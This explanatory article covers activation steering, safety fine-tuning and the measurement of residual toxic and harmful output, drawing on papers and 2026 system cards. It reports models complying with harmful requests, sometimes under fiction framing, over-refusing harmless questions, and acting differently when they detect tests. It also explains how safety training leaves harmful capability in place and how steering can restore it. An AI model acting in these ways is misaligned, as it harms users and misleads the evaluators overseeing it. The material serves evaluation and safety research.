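# Steering language models away from toxic and harmful output that safety fine-tuning leaves behind

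## What are toxic output, safety fine-tuning and activation steering?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, usually without changing its trained weights. It can be used to reduce abusive and harmful text. Developers already reduce such text with safety fine-tuning, which is extra training after a model has learned to predict web text. Safety fine-tuning makes harmful output much less likely, but not impossible, and steering is meant to reduce the residual failures.

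A prompt that invites an insult shows how the treatments differ. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, the words "You are such a piece of". The pretrained model finished the phrase with an obscenity and then repeated the whole insult. A copy that the researchers had fine-tuned on pairs of civil and toxic text continued "work. I have been a fan of your work for a long". They also steered the pretrained model by subtracting a single vector, which promotes swearwords, from its internal state as it ran. It then produced "work. I've been working on this for a while". Both treatments avoided the insult, though the continuations make little sense.

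But the obscenity was still the second most likely next word in the steered model and the third most likely in the fine-tuned one. Over 1,199 prompts known for drawing out extreme abuse, the average toxicity score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.453 in the plain model to 0.305 with that vector subtracted and 0.208 after fine-tuning. Steering with a better vector lowered the score to 0.245. So on this old and tiny model, fine-tuning reduced toxicity more than steering did, but a good deal remained with either method.

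### Three failures that need separate tests

Toxic output is insulting, hateful, threatening or obscene text. Harmful compliance is real help with a request that the model should refuse under its rules. Over-refusal is turning down a harmless request. Papers often mistakenly treat these as a single problem called "safety". A courteous, well-organised answer to someone who wants to poison a neighbour may contain no toxic words, so it would get a low toxicity score. Similarly, a method that stops GPT-2 from swearing may not stop a chat model from helping with a crime.

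The usual test for toxic output is RealToxicityPrompts, a large set of sentence beginnings. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) covers the other two failures, answering unsafe questions and refusing safe ones. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, it asks about killing a Python process and about killing a person. The researchers read every answer and marked it as compliance, refusal or a mixture. Llama 2, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions, including one about where to buy a can of coke. Mistral's 7B model refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests. Adding a safety instruction reduced its unsafe answers but raised its full refusals of safe questions from 0.8% to 9.6%. GPT-4 did best, refusing all but one of the unsafe questions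 and 6.4% of the safe ones.

Those models are now outdated, but because of the trade-off, any report that a method made a model safer should include both numbers. XSTest's unsafe prompts are a limited test of harmful compliance. Röttger and colleagues wrote them mainly to catch models that comply with every request, and they warn that the prompts are not a full safety evaluation. A full evaluation requires larger collections of harmful requests.

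### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. In the GPT-2 version that Lee and colleagues used, the list has 1,024 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 24 in this case. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DeStein*, a paper on a steering method for detoxification, write the step as

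$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $x^{l}$ is the token's vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and $m^{l}$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The running vector $x$ is the residual stream. The numbers that the model computes for a token at a given layer, in the stream or in a single attention head, are its activations.

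An MLP holds a fixed set of vectors, 4,096 per layer in this GPT-2, and adds a weighted sum of them to the stream, with weights that depend on what the stream contains. Some of these vectors make particular words more likely. In the "piece of" example, Lee and colleagues subtracted one from layer 19 that mainly promotes obscenities. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

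Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which are the same for every prompt, while steering changes the activations the model computes as it processes each prompt. The simplest form replaces $x^{l}$ with $x^{l} + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. The vector often comes from comparing activations on contrasting texts. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while a model continued "I hate you because". The model wrote "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" without the vector and "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" with it.

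### How safety fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers and training raises the probability of each token in them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The resulting model was the least toxic of those the researchers compared on RealToxicityPrompts, but human raters liked its continuations least. The researchers suspected that it was writing very short or broken text, which easily gets a low toxicity score.

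In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. InstructGPT also went through this stage. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when Ouyang and colleagues asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it had become better at following instructions. It also did worse on some standard language tests, a drop that the researchers call an "alignment tax" and that they reduced by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the training.

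Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the RLHF objective and noted that its best solution has a known form: the original model, with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Run backwards, this expresses the reward of an answer through how much more likely the trained model makes it than the original did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that needs only the language model and the pairs:

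$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_w) - s(y_l))\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the data set $D$ of such triples. $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ those of a frozen copy made before training, so the score $s(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made an answer. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely training keeps the model to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both scores are 0 and each pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the loss. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's, and pairs that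 the model still ranks wrongly count for more. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their GPT-2 this way on roughly 6,000 pairs. This barely changed any single weight and left the toxic MLP vectors in place.

### What the measures catch and miss

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts* from 100,000 sentences on web pages, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, and researchers report the highest toxicity score for each prompt, averaged across prompts (expected maximum toxicity), and the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more (toxicity probability). GPT-2 wrote at least one such continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues also found 1,225 prompts that led every untreated model they tried to write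 a continuation scoring about 0.9. The "challenge" subset that Lee and colleagues used has 1,199 prompts of this extreme kind, so results on it provide little evidence of how often a model produces toxic text in ordinary use. The dataset's prompts are sentence openings rather than conversational messages, and they don't test whether a model will help with a harmful task.

Nobody can read that many continuations, so a classifier scores them. The standard one has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which rates how likely a text is to be a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that makes people leave a discussion. On samples of 100 texts, Gehman and colleagues agreed with it 88% of the time for web documents and 80% for GPT-2's output. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service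 and found further problems. It processes only the first 501 characters of a text, which is a serious limitation for a chat model's full answers, though hardly for twenty-token continuations. Jigsaw also retrained it without version numbers. Rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version cut the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49%, so toxicity figures from different years may not be comparable. Researchers will soon be unable to check, because the service ends after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

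The obvious replacements for Perspective share many of its faults. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, was trained on comment data that Jigsaw released, and its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Scorers based on RoBERTa, a general language model that researchers fine-tune on labelled comments, likewise depend on who labelled the comments. Some evaluations now use a language model as judge. *TriEval* (2026) does so to avoid Perspective's unannounced changes, but a judge's scores are reproducible only if its version and instructions also stay fixed.

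Toxicity classifiers are known to handle dialect poorly. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran 20,000 tweets through toxic-bert, the model that Detoxify succeeded, and got an average toxicity of 0.28 for African-American English against 0.15 for standard American English. No person had labelled the tweets, so differences in content could explain part of the gap, though earlier studies of other classifiers had similar results.

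Perspective can also misjudge quoted abuse. It scores a text without information about the speaker or target, so someone who repeats a threat in order to report it can get a similar score to the person who made it. Hartmann and colleagues cite work in which replies condemning hate were classified as hateful, while hate without telltale words was missed. Newer moderation models have not fixed this. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), a model called WildGuard flagged every example of a slur that the people it targets had reclaimed. These errors are a problem for steering research because a vector that only suppresses swearwords, or even one that pushes a model away from a dialect, will do well on such scores.

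Perplexity is the usual check on fluency. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Papers measure it in two ways, and the results are not comparable. Lee and colleagues measured how well the steered model predicts existing Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3 after they subtracted the MLP vector, at a strength chosen to bring perplexity close to the fine-tuned model's. Other papers use a separate, larger model to compute the perplexity of text the steered model wrote. Both methods can miss damage that a reader would notice. In an early experiment on steering sentiment in *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), perplexity stayed at about 42 while human ratings of fluency fell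 from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5.

Word-overlap F1 compares a model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence with the real one. Precision is the share of the model's tokens that appear in the real continuation, recall is the share of the real continuation's tokens that appear in the model's, and F1 is their harmonic mean. A good continuation in different words therefore scores low. Plain GPT-2 scores only 0.193, and every treatment that Lee and colleagues tried scored between 0.192 and 0.195, which is weak evidence that the treatments did not damage the model.

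MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, where random guessing scores about 25%. It measures only whether a model picks the right option, so a steered model can keep its score and still write worse paragraphs or refuse more harmless requests.

### Steering before 2023

The idea of activation steering is older than the name, and Turner and colleagues count the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) of Dathathri and colleagues as an early antecedent. PPLM attaches a small toxicity classifier to the model. Before each new token, it computes a gradient to find how to change the stored activations of earlier tokens so that the text becomes less toxic, then shifts them slightly in that direction several times. On strings designed to provoke racist text, toxic samples fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On plain prompts that named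 an ethnic or religious group, the share fell for two groups and rose from 8% to 10% for the third. PPLM was also slow, taking 14 seconds per continuation against 0.2 for GPT-2 in Gehman and colleagues' tests. Decoding-time methods leave the activations alone and adjust the output instead. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained one small model on civil comments and another on toxic ones, and added the difference of their logits to the main model's: $z + \alpha(z^{+} - z^{-})$. Toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.52 to 0.13, and perplexity rose from 25 to 32. PPLM scored 0.518 on the same toxicity measure, almost no improvement, although it had performed best in Gehman and colleagues' comparison. They had drawn only ten continuations per prompt for PPLM instead of 25, and the worst of ten tends to be less toxic than the worst of 25. DExperts has to run three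 models at once, which Li and colleagues found added 246% to generation time with full-sized helpers, against 14% for their own method of adding vectors to activations.

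## How much harmful output remains after safety training?

Chat models released in 2026 leave much less harmful output for steering to remove than GPT-2 did. When Anthropic's testers made plainly harmful requests to its Claude models, the models gave some real help between about 1% and 4% of the time. They almost never refused a harmless request. In ordinary use, where few requests are harmful, failures should be even rarer, and normal testing cannot measure such low rates well.

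### Failure rates in current models

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5. A system card is a document of test results that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic gave several models harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages and counted the answers that helped with the harm. It also gave them sensitive but harmless prompts from the same areas and counted the refusals. Anthropic ran both tests twice on each model, once through the API (the interface for software developers) with no added instructions and once with the instructions it uses on its consumer site, claude.ai. Mythos 5 is not available on that site.

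| Model | Harmful answers, API | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 1.49% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | – | 0.03% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 1.21% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

Newer models are not steadily safer on this test. Through the API, Opus 5 gave harmful answers more often than Opus 4.8, the model it replaced, but refused fewer harmless prompts. This looks like the trade-off that XSTest showed in older models, though at far lower rates. But Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on both measures, so a model can get worse on one without improving on the other.

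Opus 5's extra failures mostly involved illegal substances and disordered eating. It sometimes gave more practical detail than harm reduction required, such as numerical targets tailored to the user. It was also more likely to produce harmful content when a user presented the request as fiction, role-play or a mock-up. Toxicity scores tend to miss failures like these, in which the model complies with a harmful request.

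Claude.ai's instructions appear to cut Opus 5's harmful answers by more than half, while slightly increasing refusals. Some of that reduction may instead come from reasoning, because the model always reasons before it answers on claude.ai, while the API figures average over runs with and without reasoning.

Rates of harmful output differ widely between subjects and between kinds of test, which an overall rate doesn't show. On single requests about child sexual exploitation, Opus 5 gave no harmful answers. Anthropic also tested longer conversations, in which another Claude model played a user with a persona and tactics specified by the company's policy experts. In the child-safety conversations, Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout in 99% of those on claude.ai but only 86% of those through the API. When it failed, it usually accepted an innocent explanation and gave too much detail, then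 refused once bad intent became clear.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports similar results. Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it handled requests about biological weapons better, but requests about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations worse. Anthropic also tested it as an agent that writes code and operates a computer, without the extra safeguards used in production. Among the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, another model from that month, also gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

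OpenAI's results are more favourable, at least for its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested the model on difficult requests taken from real use and from people trying to provoke failures. GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, refused fewer harmless ones, and applied the limits for users under 18 more consistently. Results for the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 Sol were more mixed. OpenAI found significant differences from the previous ChatGPT model only in gore and prohibited sexual content, and it added a separate filter to keep graphic sexual text from reaching users.

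These results can't be used to rank the two companies, because each wrote its own prompts and grading rules. Even one company's figures are hard to compare over time. Anthropic warns that its scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it keeps updating the tests. OpenAI also revised some of its alignment tests in September 2026 and published new results for GPT-6 Astra in an appendix.

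### What the model refuses and what classifiers block

A commercial chatbot usually has two kinds of protection. The model is trained to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers monitor the conversation and can block the model's answers. Anthropic's harmful-answer rates are for the model alone, without the classifiers, so a user of the finished product may see fewer failures.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifts some of the outer safeguards for Mythos users. Those safeguards played no part in the API results in the table above, where the two harmful-answer rates differ by less than the margin of error. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions that came out in November.

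Outer safeguards have their own form of over-refusal. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it set these safeguards to pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and the company acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Fable 5's over-refusal rate of 0.01% doesn't include those cases.

Outside safeguards can also hide a model's own failure to refuse harmful requests. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received several variants of OpenAI's model before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with the outside classifiers switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of one class of hazardous biology request. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. The variant sometimes replaced the dangerous material with something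 harmless and kept helping, which SecureBio still considered risky because the same help could apply to the dangerous version.

After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test with the classifiers still off. The variants with full production safeguards blocked every request both before and after the fix, so testing only those would not have revealed the problem. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals still matter because attackers may get past classifiers and developers may switch them off for trusted customers.

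Comparisons between companies can mix the effects of safety fine-tuning and safety classifiers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, without safety classifiers. A gap between a proprietary model and an open one may therefore come from the classifiers rather than from better safety fine-tuning, though the comparison fairly reflects what a determined person could get from each.

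The failure rate of the model alone is the better baseline for steering, since steering doesn't change any separate classifier. This rate also applies to an open-weight model whose user has added no classifier.

### Why rare failures are hard to measure

Suppose a model passes all 3,000 tests in an evaluation. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. So the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, when a model passes every test, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests.

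That limit is loose for a service with many users. A model that fails once in 100,000 queries has a 97% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. Over 100 million queries, it would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would have to run about 300,000 tests without a failure and grade every answer.

A person who wants a harmful answer can also ask repeatedly. If each try has a 0.1% chance of producing one and the tries are independent, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 1,000 tries is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A model that seems almost perfectly safe when tested with one answer per prompt may therefore give little protection against a user who keeps trying, unless the service detects the repeated attempts.

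These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and often neither is true. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Opus 5's cyber safeguards with an automated attacker that made 150 attempts at each task, and every attempt failed. By the rule of thumb, the success rate for a task is below 2% per attempt, but only for that attacker and if its attempts were independent. Testers at another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 100 hours on the same kind of task and completed one.

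The mix of test prompts also differs from the mix that users send. Anthropic's 3.66% is a share of harmful requests, not of all requests. If one real request in 10,000 were of that kind (an invented figure), the model would give about four harmful answers per million requests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safety comparisons depend heavily on the choice of tests, because calling a model safer than the last one means that it scored better on tests that someone built.

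Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. When Anthropic audited how its models behave in simulated situations, investigators examined the models' internal workings for signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. They found such signs in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic barely estimates how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The audits are separate from the harmful-request tests, so the 43% does not apply to those tests, but it is a reason to doubt that a rate from testing will hold exactly in use.

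### Estimating rare harms with a less safe model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect of repeating harmful requests. They gave 313 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trick wording, to five fairly small open-weight models with safety fine-tuning. They first generated one answer per request by always choosing the most likely next token, then drew 10,000 random answers to each request. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

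| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B failed on one request at the first try and on 56 after 10,000 tries per request. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B after a few tries per request, but less safe after 1,000.

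With so many answers, though, even rare errors by the judge add up. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of the requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests this judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's refusals. Still, some of the rarest "harmful" answers could be the judge's mistakes, and the researchers list the judge as a possible source of error.

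Drawing 10,000 answers per request is too expensive for routine use, so Angell and colleagues turned to importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They draw answers from a version of the model that fails more often, then correct for how much more often it fails. To make this version, they use activation steering in the opposite direction from the usual safety application, adding a vector that makes harmful answers more likely. The estimate for a request $c$ is

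$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i|c)}{q(x_i|c)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are answers from the steered model, $q$ is the probability that the steered model gives to an answer, and $p$ is the probability that the original model gives to the same answer. $h$ is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 if not. Both probabilities are easy to compute, because a language model gives a probability for every token and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer.

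Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times, the steered model does so once in 10, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Of 500 answers from the steered model, about 50 will be harmful. Counting each as 1/1,000 gives a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

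In practice, the weights vary from answer to answer, and a few very large ones can make the estimate unreliable. The steered model therefore has to fail often while still writing the kind of harmful answer that the original would write. Steering that is too weak leaves failures rare, while steering that is too strong produces answers that the original would almost never write, which get almost no weight in the estimate. Angell and colleagues keep the steered model close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities and by letting the original finish answers that the steered model began. They choose the settings automatically on a tenth of the requests.

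With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples across their tests, and they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions, and it helped most where those failures were rarest. But the researchers excluded requests from the main comparison if 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harmful answer, so the comparison provides little evidence about rates far below 1 in 10,000, where the method would be most useful. The estimate will usually be too low if the steered model seldom writes the particular harmful answers that the original would give.

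The estimates also varied widely with wording. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 10 million. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, it was 28%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. Testing a single phrasing is therefore not enough to judge how a model handles a question. The section "Why does safety training fail in situations it did not cover?" discusses the causes.

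The researchers also used the estimates to predict the worst case among new requests. If a share $F$ of requests have a failure probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds it is $1 - F^n$. They estimated $F$ from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and the predictions matched the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test because a random split can put rewordings of the same question in both parts.

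So far, the researchers have tested the method only on single questions to models that do not reason before answering. They describe how to extend it to reasoning models and longer conversations. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so Anthropic or OpenAI could apply it to their own models, but outside evaluators would need their help.

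## What does safety training change inside the model?

Safety fine-tuning mostly changes when a model produces harmful text, and has much less effect on what it can produce. Angell and colleagues' sampling method depends on this. It makes fine-tuned models fail more often by adding a vector to their activations, without teaching them anything new. Researchers who compared small models before and after training found that the parts that promote insults remain, but that many small changes elsewhere outweigh them. How much the remaining capability matters for safety depends on who can access it. The detailed evidence comes from models far smaller than today's chatbots.

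### How an MLP layer writes to the residual stream

Following Lee and colleagues, one can write the weighted sum of vectors that an MLP adds to the residual stream as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the stream as it enters the MLP and $d$ is the number of neurons in the layer. Every neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, which stay the same for every prompt. The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ is large when the stream points the same way as the key. The function $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers close to zero. The result, $m_i$, is the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds its value vector to the stream multiplied by that number.

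If we ignore later layers, we can calculate a value vector's effect on the next token directly. The model computes the logit of each token $w$ as the dot product of the stream with the token's vector $e_w$, so adding $m_i v_i$ to the stream raises the logit by $m_i (e_w \cdot v_i)$. If $e_w \cdot v_i$ is 0.5 and the activation $m_i$ is 3, the logit rises by 1.5, which makes the token about 4.5 times likelier relative to tokens whose logits stay the same. Only the activation depends on the prompt, so a vector that promotes an insult has no effect until some text activates its neuron.

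What activates a neuron can be quite different from what it writes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in response to both a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

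Llama and most other recent models compute $m_i$ as a product of two terms, one of which acts as a gate on the other. The output is still a sum of value vectors scaled by activations, so the same analysis works.

### Toxic vectors that remain but are less active

Lee and colleagues used this picture in 2024 to study how DPO had changed GPT-2. To find a direction that represented toxicity, they first trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled toxic or not. The probe's input was the last layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment's tokens. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, and the tokens closest to its direction were obscenities.

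They then looked for value vectors pointing the same way, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The 128 closest vectors were somewhat specialised. One in layer 19 promotes swearwords, one in layer 12 promotes words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace" and "coward". Subtracting such vectors made the model's output less toxic, which shows that they contribute to toxicity.

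For the DPO training, the researchers made 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's most likely one. They generated the rejected one by using PPLM, the early steering method, to push GPT-2 towards toxic text, with their probe as the classifier. The model stopped improving after roughly 6,000 pairs.

Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before safety training, which means that no vector had turned by more than about 8 degrees. The toxic value vectors still promoted the same words, but their activations were lower on the 1,199 challenge prompts. The direction of the residual stream at these neurons had shifted slightly away from their key vectors, and the shift was similar across prompts.

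The shift in the residual stream came from value vectors in the earlier layers, even though those vectors had moved in the opposite direction. Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of the change. If training adds $-\delta$ to a value vector whose activation is $-0.05$, the neuron's contribution to the stream changes by $+0.05\,\delta$. Thousands of these contributions add up to a shift large enough to avoid activating the toxic neurons, while no single weight has to change much.

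Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic capability instead of removing it. They also showed that a small internal change could restore the fine-tuned model's original level of toxicity. This result is much better evidence for their conclusion than the similarity of the weights before and after DPO. Tiny changes to many weights can alter behaviour a great deal, as they do in DPO, so a model could lose an ability even if its weights stayed nearly identical.

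The researchers suspect that training changes the model in this way because DPO penalises drifting from the original model. They contrast their result with work by Jain and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on artificial tasks and found that the changes were concentrated in late layers. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. This conjecture is worth testing because, if it is right, a different training objective could leave less of the capability behind.

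### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

If DPO works mainly by making toxic neurons less active, then making only those neurons less active should give most of the benefit. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* and found that it gives rather little of it. Lee co-wrote the paper, which partly corrects his own earlier account.

In this test, called activation patching, researchers choose a set of neurons in the pretrained model and fix only their activations, using each neuron's average value in the DPO-trained model. The resulting drop in toxicity estimates what those neurons contribute. Yang and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 medium, the version Lee and colleagues had used, and on three newer models, with the same prompts and training pairs as before. In each model, they patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to that model's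 toxicity probe. They scored the text with Detoxify instead of Perspective, which is why untreated GPT-2 scores 0.545 here and 0.453 in the earlier paper.

| Model | Untreated | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
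| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

In GPT-2, DPO lowers toxicity from 0.545 to 0.210, a drop of 0.335. Patching the toxic neurons lowers it to 0.465, a drop of 0.080, which is 24% of DPO's reduction. In Llama, patching gives 3% of DPO's reduction (0.008 of 0.255). So the toxic neurons have a modest role in GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues built their account on, and almost none in Llama, which is larger and newer.

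Yang and colleagues got the same score, 0.488, when they patched a much larger set in Llama, about 61,000 neurons that had been adding to toxicity through positive activations and that DPO had made less active. The result therefore doesn't seem to be explained by 256 neurons being a far smaller share of Llama's roughly 460,000 than of GPT-2's 98,304.

The rest of the effect comes from neurons that nobody would pick out as toxic. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation times the extent to which its value vector points along the probe:

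$$c_i = m_i\,\frac{v_i \cdot W}{\lVert W \rVert}$$

where $W$ is the probe's direction. DPO lowered this number for 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons, depending on the model, and raised it for the others. The shifts are mostly tiny and largely cancel, leaving a net move away from toxicity in each layer. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose contribution fell into four groups, by the direction of the value vector and the sign of the activation before training.

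| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change in activation | Share in GPT-2 | Share in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls further below zero | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

A neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity pushes the model slightly towards toxic words when its activation is negative. Moving that activation from $-0.10$ to $-0.08$ weakens the push by a fifth. GPT-2 has very many of these neurons, and together they matter much more than the few that promote swearwords directly.

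Patching all four groups brought Llama's toxicity down to 0.278, about 85% of what DPO achieved, and Gemma's to 0.260, about 94%. In GPT-2 and Mistral it lowered toxicity by more than DPO did, to 0.139 and 0.138. This was possible because the researchers patched only neurons that they knew DPO had moved the right way, and left out the other half, which it had moved the wrong way. Because they chose the neurons like this, a large effect was to be expected. The patched models' output also overlapped less with real Wikipedia text. GPT-2's F1 fell from 0.193 to 0.170, compared with 0.195 after DPO. The four groups therefore account for most of the drop in toxicity, but patching them doesn't reproduce the DPO model.

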